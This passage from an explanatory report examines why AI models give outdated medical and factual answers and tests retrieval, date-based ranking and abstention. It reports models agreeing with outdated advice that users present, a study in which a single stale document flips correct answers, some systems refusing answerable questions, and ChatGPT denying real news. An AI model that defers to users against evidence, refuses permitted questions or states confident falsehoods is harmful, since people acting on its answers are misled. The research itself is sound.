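An old verdict has had more time than a new one to spread through textbooks, websites and later studies. Suppose that writers repeat whichever verdict is current at a steady rate and nobody deletes old pages. In the antibiotics example, text collected up to 2023 would contain eight years of mentions of the 2011 verdict and four years of mentions of the 2019 verdict, so two thirds of the mentions would be out of date. With text up to 2025, the share would still be 57%. The new verdict would not have as many mentions as the old one until 2027, so a recent training cutoff does not guarantee up-to-date knowledge.

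The evidence in *Facts Fade Fast* is mixed. The researchers searched OLMo 2's public training text and found the titles of older reviews more often than those of newer ones. Five models' average scores on the full set were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' cutoffs were in 2023, so they cannot explain a decline that started years before. But OLMo 2 did better against the new verdicts. Updated Cochrane reviews often keep their titles, so a count of titles doesn't show which verdict the text contained. Newer reviews may also ask harder questions, which could explain the lower scores.

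*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that repetition matters. RedPajama, a public training set, includes a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but more than 80% of its Wikipedia pages are older versions from general web crawls. A model trained on this text best predicted the wording of mid-2019 pages. Models trained on another collection, which contained its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, closely matched the March 2020 wording. When the developers removed the repeated copies, the best match moved to an earlier date.

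A model may also have stored newer facts but still answer with older ones. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, gave answers that best matched 2019. Further training on other questions with 2022 answers improved its score for that year by up to 62%, which suggests that it had already stored some of the newer facts. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in small open models when questions about officeholders included a date.

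The pattern persists in recent models. On *KoAGE* (2026), a test of newly coined Korean words, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71 on words from reports for 2020 and 41 on words from reports for 2024, although its official cutoff is in February 2026. Across five recent models, words with more mentions were easier, and older words were easier even after accounting for mentions. Repetition therefore probably explains some but not all of the decline, though *KoAGE* could only estimate how often each word appeared in the models' training text.

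### Tests on revised clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines also change as evidence accumulates. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". The table shows results for five of the 14 models they tested.

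| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Other wrong answers | "I don't know" | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

This design separates outdated answers from other mistakes better than the three labels do. GPT-5 chose the outdated advice about ten times as often as the average of the two other wrong answers. Some of that difference may be because real former advice is more plausible than an invented alternative.

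Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer advice appears less often in training text, the same explanation as in *Facts Fade Fast*. But another of their results seems to contradict it. When asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as on the current one. If the older advice dominated the training text, it should have been easier to recall. The models may have picked whatever seemed best today and ignored the year in the question. The researchers also asked whether particular advice was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026, and GPT-5 dated the change correctly in only about 4% of cases.

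Models also tend to agree with outdated advice when a user presents it. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o endorsed about 90% of current recommendations on HIV and diabetes but rejected only 39.5% of outdated ones. The researchers wrote the "outdated" versions themselves, so the result may reflect a tendency to agree more than memory of old guidelines. A patient who asks a chatbot to confirm advice from an old leaflet would face the same problem.

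Giving a model the text of a new guideline helps a great deal. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a test of GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization changed its hepatitis B guidelines in 2024. On five cases for which the 2015 and 2024 guidelines differed, GPT-4's advice was 51% consistent with the new guidelines without the guideline text and 91% consistent when the text was provided.

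Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test, reported in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They gave 14 models both the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for 1,709 real revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the direction of the change in 98.0% of its answers, gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, and included every important part of the revision in 77.9%.

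In a detailed analysis of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 41.5% of answers were incomplete, but only 5.9% kept superseded advice. The other incomplete answers often left out a condition or gave the wrong strength of recommendation. Telling the model to put the new evidence first reduced the share with superseded advice to 4.3%, but did not clearly increase the share of complete answers.

These tests do not directly measure the newest models. The models in *Facts Fade Fast* are about two years old or more, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol is much closer to the models now in use, but Zeng and colleagues' main results for it depend on giving it the new text. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra. Newer models probably recall more of the guidelines from 2023 and 2024, but the results for Korean words suggest that their knowledge of the last year or two before the cutoff is still thin.

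### Why patients and clinicians can't easily see the error

The 2014 probiotics review that Mistral cited is a real paper by experts, and it reached the conclusion Mistral gave. A careful reader could check it and become more confident in the outdated answer. To find the mistake, the reader would have to look for a later version of the review. An invented study is easier to expose because a search for it finds nothing.

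Clinicians have more knowledge to check an answer against, but some of it may be equally old. A doctor who trained when the earlier advice was standard, even a few years ago, would think it correct, and an old textbook would contain the same advice. A hospital can compare a risk model's predictions with what happens to its patients, but a doctor who asks a chatbot one question has no such record.

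Many answers don't name a source. GPT-4o mentioned "studies" in 13,493 of its 16,501 answers to MedRevQA but "Cochrane" in only two. Asking for the source may not help much. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recognise guideline advice in a conversation and name the guideline it came from. GPT-5 recognised the advice in 79.5% of cases but gave the right title in only 29.7%. Without the title, a user can't find out which version the advice came from or whether a newer one exists.

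### Measured errors and harm to patients

All of these studies measured models' answers, and none followed patients who received the advice, so they do not document any harm. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, two physicians judged 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically incorrect, so some of the errors could affect treatment.

Outdated medical advice can be dangerous. Wu and colleagues cite the NICE-SUGAR trial, which found that strict blood sugar control increased deaths in critically ill patients, although doctors had previously thought it beneficial. If a model recommends a treatment that researchers have since found harmful, following its advice could be worse than doing nothing. A patient may also miss out on an effective treatment because the model still answers that there is not enough evidence for it.

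The number of patients at risk also depends on what people ask. The 721 guideline questions all concern advice that changed, so GPT-5's 15.1% is not its rate of outdated answers in ordinary use. If, for illustration, 5% of a clinic's questions concerned changed advice and GPT-5 chose the old version at the same rate, 1,000 questions would produce seven or eight outdated answers. A clinician might notice some of them before acting.

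## Searching for current documents, and what happens when the documents are old

In the hepatitis B test, GPT-4's advice improved sharply once it had the text of the new guideline, but the researchers had chosen the right guideline for it. A chatbot connected to the web has to find the guideline itself, and the 2015 version may still be online beside the 2024 one.

### From a question to an answer

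Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and answering from them instead of from trained memory alone. A typical system works like this:

1. Query. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. Search. A search engine returns pages that match. Many engines turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how closely two lists agree, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated texts.
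3. Ranking. Software, sometimes another language model, sorts the pages and keeps the best few.
4. Reading. The system adds text from those pages to the model's prompt. The model may also open whole pages or search again.
5. Answer. The model writes an answer from the pages and from its trained memory.

Old information can get in at several of these steps. The system may not search at all, as happened with the questions about Maduro's capture. A model whose training ended in 2024 may add "2024" to a query about the latest election. A search may also return stored results instead of reaching the live web. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the delivery company DoorDash that stores search results and reuses them for similar queries. When they ran the same 500 queries a second time, 99.4% of the results came from the store.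 Stored results on fast-changing subjects expire sooner, but until they do, users get the results of an earlier search.

### How much searching helps

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that tests whether models can answer with current facts. Some questions have answers that never change, some have answers that change over several years or within a year, and some rest on a false premise. In April 2023, GPT-4 answered 28.6% of the 500 test questions correctly without search. The researchers then searched Google for each question and put the results into the prompt with their sources and dates. This raised GPT-4's accuracy to 75.6% overall, and from 12.0% to 59.2% on the fastest-changing facts.

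The 47-point gain was measured under strict scoring, which marked an answer wrong for one false or outdated detail and gave no credit for refusals. Under looser scoring, the gain was 31 points. Accuracy also rose from 64.3% to 94.4% on questions whose answers never change, so part of the benefit came from filling gaps in the model's knowledge.

Another of their results is relevant to the Maduro denials. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to check whether the question had a valid premise, its accuracy on questions with valid premises fell from 62.5% to 27.1%. GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about three points.

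More recent tests use newer models and different selections of FreshQA questions, so the rows below aren't strictly comparable. The last row comes from *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

| Published | Model | Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-4 | 500 of all kinds | 28.6% | 75.6% |
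| June 2026 | Average of five, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | A sample | 56.4% | 72.6% |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 49 that change fast and need several steps | 69.4% | 85.7% |

Scores without search have risen most, but FreshQA has also become easier to answer from memory. Of the 49 questions in the last row, 33 refer to 2025 and none to 2026, while GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, point out that FreshQA's questions stay the same and their answers often change slowly and predictably. Their test uses news from after the models' cutoffs, and accuracy ranges from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the software around it and the number of searches allowed.

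Whether search helps also depends on the tool. On all 144 questions in the October test, GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search, 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, and only 41.0% with Tavily, an outside search engine.

Hu and colleagues also traced where the failures arose. They checked whether the fetched pages contained the answer, then reran the question with only the correct pages. If the model succeeded but failed again when the other pages were put back, those pages had misled it. Of the failures they reviewed, 89% of GPT-5.4's and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's involved a mistake after the search. Only 28% and 23%, respectively, involved a bad query or a search that missed the right page, and some failures counted in both groups.

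The researchers also found mistakes in the answer key, and 76% of these were answers that had changed since somebody wrote them down.

### When an outdated document overrides a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether giving a model an old document can make it perform worse than giving it none. They collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

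They first asked each question without a document and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They then added one outdated document and asked again. The poisoning rate is

wrong answers with the outdated document / correct answers without it

Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 185 of 200. The table shows poisoning rates for four open models prompted to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. The GPT-5.5 figures come from a smaller stress test of only 18 software and 15 policy questions.

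| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the "document" was a single line with a year and a recommendation, and the main test labelled it as the most current documentation. With a neutral label and no instruction to follow the line, the medical rate was 37% for Qwen2.5 7B and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the instruction raised the rates to 75% and 66%. Losing about a third of the correct answers to one old line of text is still a serious failure, and some companies do tell their chatbots to answer from company documents.

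The same trust in documents is also what makes retrieval useful. When the researchers supplied the current medical document instead, the models they tested corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes and lost no correct answers. These figures give a rough idea of how many outdated documents a system can tolerate. Qwen2.5 7B answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly without a document, 86 with the current document, and about 12 with the outdated one, if the old document never corrected a mistake. If a share s of documents is outdated, retrieval helps as long as

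86 × (1 − s) + 12 × s > 51

so s has to be below about 47%. GPT-5.5 got 83 right from memory and kept only nine of those answers after reading the outdated document. Even if current documents made it right on all 87 questions, retrieval would help only if fewer than about 5% of documents were outdated. This applies only to questions on which the advice has changed, but it means that the more a model knows, the more harm old documents can do. For comparison, human checkers in *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) rated 89.5% of web search results as accurate, though not all the errors were outdated facts.

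### What the dates told the models

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the failure to models' difficulty in deciding whether a document still applies. For 50 of the reversals, they kept the old document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to answer. The old answer was right on the earlier date and wrong on the later one. When the prompt gave only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B switched answers in six of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in seven. When it also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

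They also looked inside the two large models, using up to 20 questions that each model had answered correctly on both dates. They copied the model's internal state for the answering date from a prompt in which the document was still valid into one in which it was out of date. This moved the model's preference back to the old answer, while copying the state for the document's own date had almost no effect. The same parts of the network also helped compare ordinary dates and numbers. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can use information about whether a document is still valid but don't reliably infer it from dates.

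That is a harsh way to judge the dates-only test, because dates alone don't show whether advice has changed. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force in 2026. To reject it, the model has to have information about its replacement, from memory or another page. Once the prompt gives the end date, the model only has to compare dates. The result is encouraging mainly for publishers, who could put end dates on their pages.

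### Whether models notice that a document is wrong

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with documents that were false rather than old. The researchers altered 2,250 passages by swapping names, shifting dates, inserting contradictions or adding distracting evidence, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly with an ordinary prompt. Accuracy rose to 73.5% when the prompt told it to override text that conflicted with established facts, and to 78.1% when it also had to write out the text's answer and its own, compare them, and examine the disputed claim.

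Accuracy on shifted dates rose much less, from 68.8% to 71.3%, which is within the margin of error. Outdated advice is probably at least as hard to catch, because it was an established fact when the model's older training text was written.

The two experiments used opposite instructions, and both had large effects, but neither instruction is safe in general. The conflict looks the same to a model whether its own knowledge or the page is out of date. Telling it to trust its memory would protect it from a withdrawn guideline, but could also make it reject the first reports of Maduro's capture.

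Noticing that information is outdated doesn't always change a model's answer. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify the outdated medical documents, it labelled all 87 as superseded. When told to follow the documents, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of 53 questions it had previously got right. The labels weren't very informative, since it also called 39 of the 87 current documents superseded. *BlindToChange* (2026) cites a similar finding by Wallat and colleagues, that models reasoned about whether a fact had changed but rarely used that reasoning in the final answer.

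### Old and current pages together

A real search usually returns several pages, so the current one may be among them. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this case with old and new versions of Wikipedia articles. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly when given the current passage and two irrelevant ones. Adding one outdated passage reduced this to 80.8%, although the prompt gave today's date and the date each passage was last changed, and told the model to prefer the latest information. When the search found only the outdated passage, models gave more confident wrong answers than when it found neither version.

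The order of the passages made a large difference, but the better order varied by model. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.0% with the newest passage first and 74.4% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5 7B scored 40.8% with the newest first and 61.7% with the oldest first.

Newer models seem to cope better with outdated pages. In the controlled test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with only the correct pages and 64.6% with outdated pages added. Its score fell further, to 55.6%, when pages that answered a slightly different question replaced some of the outdated ones, and to 43.1% when the mix also included invented claims and old pages with new dates.

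### Four kinds of date

A retrieval system can use several dates to judge how current a page is. The publication date shows when the page first appeared. The modification date shows when somebody last changed it, but Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that most updates to web pages are minor, and fixing a typo can be enough to reset the date. The last-checked date, when somebody confirmed that the content still holds, is the most useful but the least often available.

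The fourth date is today's, which a model needs to work out how old a page is. Including a date in the prompt can also lead a model to answer with a newer fact that it has stored but would otherwise pass over. When Hossain and colleagues tested small open models, this happened in 61% to 81% of such cases.

### Ranking pages by age

A search system can also lower the rank of old pages automatically. A common formula is

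score = similarity × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

The half-life is the time it takes for a page's score to halve. Suppose it is two years, and a traveller asks whether a country requires a visa. A ministry page from three years ago has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, so it scores 0.80 × 0.5^1.5, or 0.28. A travel blog from six months ago has a similarity of 0.70 and scores 0.70 × 0.5^0.25, or 0.59, so it ranks above the ministry page.

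If the visa rule hasn't changed in three years, the ministry page is still correct and the formula has ranked the best source too low. Or the ministry may have published its page because the rule changed three years ago, and the blogger may have copied the old rule from a guidebook last spring. The formula ranks the pages the same way in both cases because it uses the age of the page, not the age of the rule.

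A last-checked date would help with the first problem. If the ministry confirmed its page a month ago and the system counted the page's age from then, the page would score 0.78 and rank above the blog. The date wouldn't help with the second problem if the blogger also claimed to have checked the rule.

The choice of half-life can change which page ranks higher. A half-life of two years assumes that about 29% of facts change within a year. If only one in fifty changes, as in the earlier example with λ = 0.02, the half-life should be about 35 years. The ministry page would then score higher, 0.75 to 0.69. In practice, half-lives can be much shorter. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent program, uses 30 days, which may suit notes about a user's current projects but not visa rules.

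Some systems add the age term instead of multiplying by it. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life), with a default half-life of 14 days. With that half-life, both pages in the example are so old that the second term is almost zero, and the ministry page scores higher, 0.56 to 0.49.

A better approach is to give different kinds of facts different shelf lives. In an example from *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), a patient's treatment has a shelf life of 98 days, so a ten-day-old record of it keeps 90% of its score. A genetic test result could reasonably keep its score for decades. But a person or program has to decide which kind of fact a page contains.

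When Ouyang and colleagues used a similar formula to rank articles by age, the share of searches with an outdated article in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current article also fell, from 87% to 70%. Ahmed and colleagues tried a ranking that gave equal weight to similarity and recency, with a small bonus for pages that mentioned replacing earlier advice. With accurate dates, it reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but more than half of the previously correct answers were still lost. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document.

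### Do models prefer recent text too much?

Fang and colleagues tested whether language models that rank search results favour newer pages because of their dates alone. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then added invented publication dates, giving the bottom passage 2025 and the top one 1926, and asked for a new ranking. Every model moved passages with newer dates up. The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places.

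The effect is consistent but modest, since ranking only by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer. In a separate test on pairs of equally relevant passages, assigning new dates reversed up to 25% of the models' preferences on average. That is more worrying, because old and new versions of the same advice are often hard to tell apart except by date. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones were less affected.

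Hu and colleagues found that newer models still rely on a page's date and web address. Giving outdated pages the dates of the correct ones reduced accuracy by 7.3 points. Giving false pages the web addresses of the correct ones reduced it by 23.6 points, so the apparent source seems to matter more than the date. Relying on the source is sensible if the address is genuine, since a ministry is usually a better authority than a blog, but ministries also leave old pages online.

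### When searching removes staleness

Retrieval works best when someone maintains a page, the search uses its current version, and old versions are removed or clearly marked. One correction to the page then reaches every system that reads it, without anyone retraining a model. The publisher can help by stating when a rule took effect and what it replaced. Aircraft navigation databases are published with start and end dates, but the end date of a medical guideline is usually unknown until a new one appears, and someone then has to add it to the old page.

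When a chatbot's search relies on a page that nobody maintains, the user gets the page's outdated information instead of the model's. If a directory still lists a pharmacy on Mill Street that has closed, a chatbot that uses the listing will send a parent there, and citing the directory will make the answer look checked. A newer model or a better search engine can't fix the error, because it is in the directory.

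A system can sometimes get round an outdated document by consulting a source that is corrected independently. A search of local news about 24th Street Place might have found the television reports on the missing bridge, and the school in Minab had its own website. Several pages that agree are much weaker evidence if they copied one another. Ten travel blogs that took the old visa rule from the same guidebook are no better evidence than the guidebook alone, but a model that counts pages would count ten for the old rule and only the ministry's against it.

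## Declining to answer when knowledge may be out of date

A chatbot that can't search, or finds only the old visa rule, can still decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. This helps users only if the chatbot declines when its answer is probably wrong and answers the rest of the time. To do that, it needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and a rule for when to decline.

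### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and no answer scores 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering scores on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses c = 9 points, a correct answer gains 1 and declining scores 0, the system should answer only if it has more than a 0.9 chance of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating such thresholds in benchmark instructions. They think the ideal penalty would match the likely harm from a mistake, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user.

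The probability p that a model's answer is correct falls as its knowledge ages. Suppose a model has a fact right with probability 0.95 at its cutoff, and facts of that kind change at a rate of 10% a year. By the ageing formula, the probability after t years is 0.95 × e^(−0.1t), which falls below 0.9 when t = ln(0.95/0.9)/0.1, or 0.54 years. The model should therefore stop answering about six and a half months after its cutoff. The table shows how long it could keep answering with other penalties and rates of change.

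| Penalty c | Threshold | 2% change a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 32 years | 6.4 years | 15 months |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12 years | 2.4 years | 6 months |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2.7 years | 6.5 months | 1.3 months |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was nineteen months past its cutoff in September 2026. By then, p for the fact in the example would be about 0.81, so the model should answer if c is 3 and decline if c is 9.

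### Why an outdated answer looks reliable

The usual ways of estimating p work badly for outdated facts. One common check is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers, because invented answers tend to vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one author's birthday, it gave three different dates. But an outdated fact appears as true in the training text, often on many pages, so the model tends to give the same outdated answer every time.

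*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on 1,342 facts about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database that records when people take up and leave a post. The researchers turned them into 3,511 questions, each about a particular year from 2010 to 2026, and asked each model all of them. They counted a fact as changed if the leader, coach, chair or owner at the model's cutoff was different from the one in April 2026.

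Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since. A model with a 2022 cutoff is asked to name the coach in 2026. A and B are both outdated answers, but the researchers call A "stale recall" because A had left before the cutoff, and B "obsolete current" because B still had the job then. They call naming someone who never coached the team "confabulation". For a model with a 2024 cutoff, the coach has not changed since the cutoff, so A or B would be an "anachronism" and C would be "stable correct".

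| Model | Cutoff | Stale recall | Obsolete current | Invented, on changed facts | Correct, on unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 190 | 165 | 864 | 279 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 58 | 46 | 395 | 422 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 76 | 81 | 332 | 538 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 18 | 19 | 226 | 261 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 71 | 56 | 135 | 763 |
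| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 41 | 29 | 187 | 352 |

Most of the remaining answers were other errors about unchanged facts. These models mostly could not name who held the post, and few of their mistakes were outdated answers. The count of invented answers may be too high, because a real former coach missing from Wikidata would be counted as invented. The two Gemma models have the same cutoff, but the larger one gave 127 outdated answers and the smaller one 70, probably because the larger one had learned more former holders. Larger commercial models have learned far more, so outdated answers may make up a bigger share of their errors.

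### A signal inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a sign of outdated knowledge in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to an answer. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state as the model begins its answer, w contains a weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. A positive score means the fact has probably changed since the cutoff. The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise a probe could do well just by detecting a recent year in the question.

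The probe's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. Methods based on confidence or correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. A check that flagged the least certain answers missed 55% of the stale recall cases. In 31% of those cases, the model was more confident than it typically was when it was right.

The ageing formula did better than any confidence check when it used each fact's own past rate of change. It scored 0.71 on the questions where it could be used, compared with 0.91 for the probe.

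Since a model can't contain news from after its training, the probe may be detecting information in the hidden state that helps predict a change, such as how long someone had held a post, how often the post changes hands or when a term ends. The probe worked less well for facts with few dated mentions in a large public collection of training text, which fits this explanation.

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal reflects each model's own knowledge. They asked two models identical questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs, and the probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. Pennsylvania was one of several American states that got new governors in January 2023, after Llama 2's cutoff and before Mistral's. Llama 2's probe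 could have learned from other states that governors had often changed, without any signal about Pennsylvania in particular. The probe probably learned more than this, since it still averaged 0.82 on kinds of fact absent from its training.

A second probe separated stale recall from invention, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.995. The evidence is weak for some models because they had few cases. Qwen had 18, so a test on a fifth of the facts would include about four. Moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by about 0.25.

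### What a product would need

Elbadry and colleagues used the probe to choose which answers to check against a database. Checking the 20% of answers selected by the probe caught 63% of the stale facts, compared with 49% when they were selected by the ageing formula, 45% when selected by the model's uncertainty about the first word, and 20% when selected at random.

To use the probe in a product, a company would need access to the model's hidden states. Developers and anyone running an open model have this access, but businesses that use a model through an online service usually don't. The company would also have to train a new probe for every model, using facts that have changed since that model's cutoff. Few such facts exist when a model is new. At a rate of 10% a year, only about 3% of facts change in the first four months, whereas Elbadry and colleagues had 22 to 43 months of changes.

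The company would then have to convert the scores into probabilities, because the abstention rule requires p, which a good ranking doesn't supply. It would also need to test the probe on longer answers and larger models, since the existing tests covered only questions answered with a name and six models with at most 9 billion parameters.

False alarms do more harm when a system declines to answer than when it searches. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions concern facts that have changed, and the probe flags 200. Even if it caught all 30, the other 170 flagged answers would be current. An unnecessary search takes a few seconds, but an unnecessary refusal leaves the user without a correct answer. The probe therefore seems better suited to deciding when to search than when to decline. A company without access to hidden states could get much of the benefit by always searching for facts that change often,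 such as the names of officeholders.

### How well models decline

Most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. When a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

Guessing from outdated knowledge scores especially well on ordinary benchmarks, because old answers are often still right. Suppose a model has old information about 100 officeholders, 80 of whom are still in office. If each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers lose nothing, answering every question scores 80 and declining them all scores 0. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, answering them all would score 80 − 180, or −100. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because without a penalty a guess still scores better on average than a refusal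 when the search finds nothing useful.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline. Its "stale" category contains FreshQA questions whose answers had changed since the models' latest cutoff. On these, models that were more accurate on other questions declined less often. Across all categories, two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less on average than the versions they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave definite answers. When models declined, they were mostly right to, and they declined more often when given instructions describing when to abstain.

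Those models are now old, and newer tests have checked whether models adjust to the penalty for a mistake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stated penalties of 0.1 to 100 in the prompt and found that ten models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same for 11 leading models, with penalties from 1 to 100.

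On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, all ten of Wang and colleagues' models scored below zero when the penalty was 10 or more, so they would have done better by never answering. When the researchers applied the abstention rule for the models, using each model's stated confidence as p, every score improved but none rose above zero. GPT-5-nano's went from −0.69 to almost zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty and don't act on it. On this test, though, the stated confidence was poorly calibrated. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points.

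Other evidence suggests that some models respond to the stakes, though not enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a later test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they still scored worse than if they had declined every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, with no stated threshold, declined only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Even if its confidence fell as it should while a fact aged, it would keep giving the fact in the earlier example for nine years.

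Moon's own experiments on 12 versions of small open models showed that wording affected abstention far more than the penalty did. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. When Moon made the models answer every question, they got 35% to 61% right. This means that, with the extra line, the models on average could have correctly answered at least a quarter of all the questions but declined to, though some of those answers would have been lucky guesses.

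This evidence does not show how the newest models behave. The most recent model Wang and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash, dates from December 2025.

### The cost of refusing

A system can easily avoid errors by refusing too many questions. *MARO* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, tested several set-ups on 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions. One refused all ten unanswerable questions in its first run, but also refused 18 of the answerable ones, so nearly two thirds of its refusals were unnecessary. Another never clearly refused. Instead, it mostly admitted that the reports lacked the answer and then supplied related information.

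A fair benchmark has to count unnecessary abstentions as well as failures to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does this by asking each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once without it. A model should abstain only when the right answer is missing.

The abstention rule also gives a refusal a score of zero, as if the user then did nothing. Many users will ask someone else or find another website. Suppose the next source is right with probability q and the user acts on what it says. Refusing then scores q − c(1 − q) on average, and answering is better when

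p − c(1 − p) > q − c(1 − q)

This simplifies to p > q, whatever the penalty. If travellers turned away by a chatbot ask a forum that is right 80% of the time, a chatbot that is right 85% of the time should answer, even with a penalty of 9. If they go to the ministry's website, which is right 99% of the time, the chatbot should send them there. On the morning of Maduro's capture, news sites had the story, so declining to answer would have been much better than denying it, as ChatGPT did.

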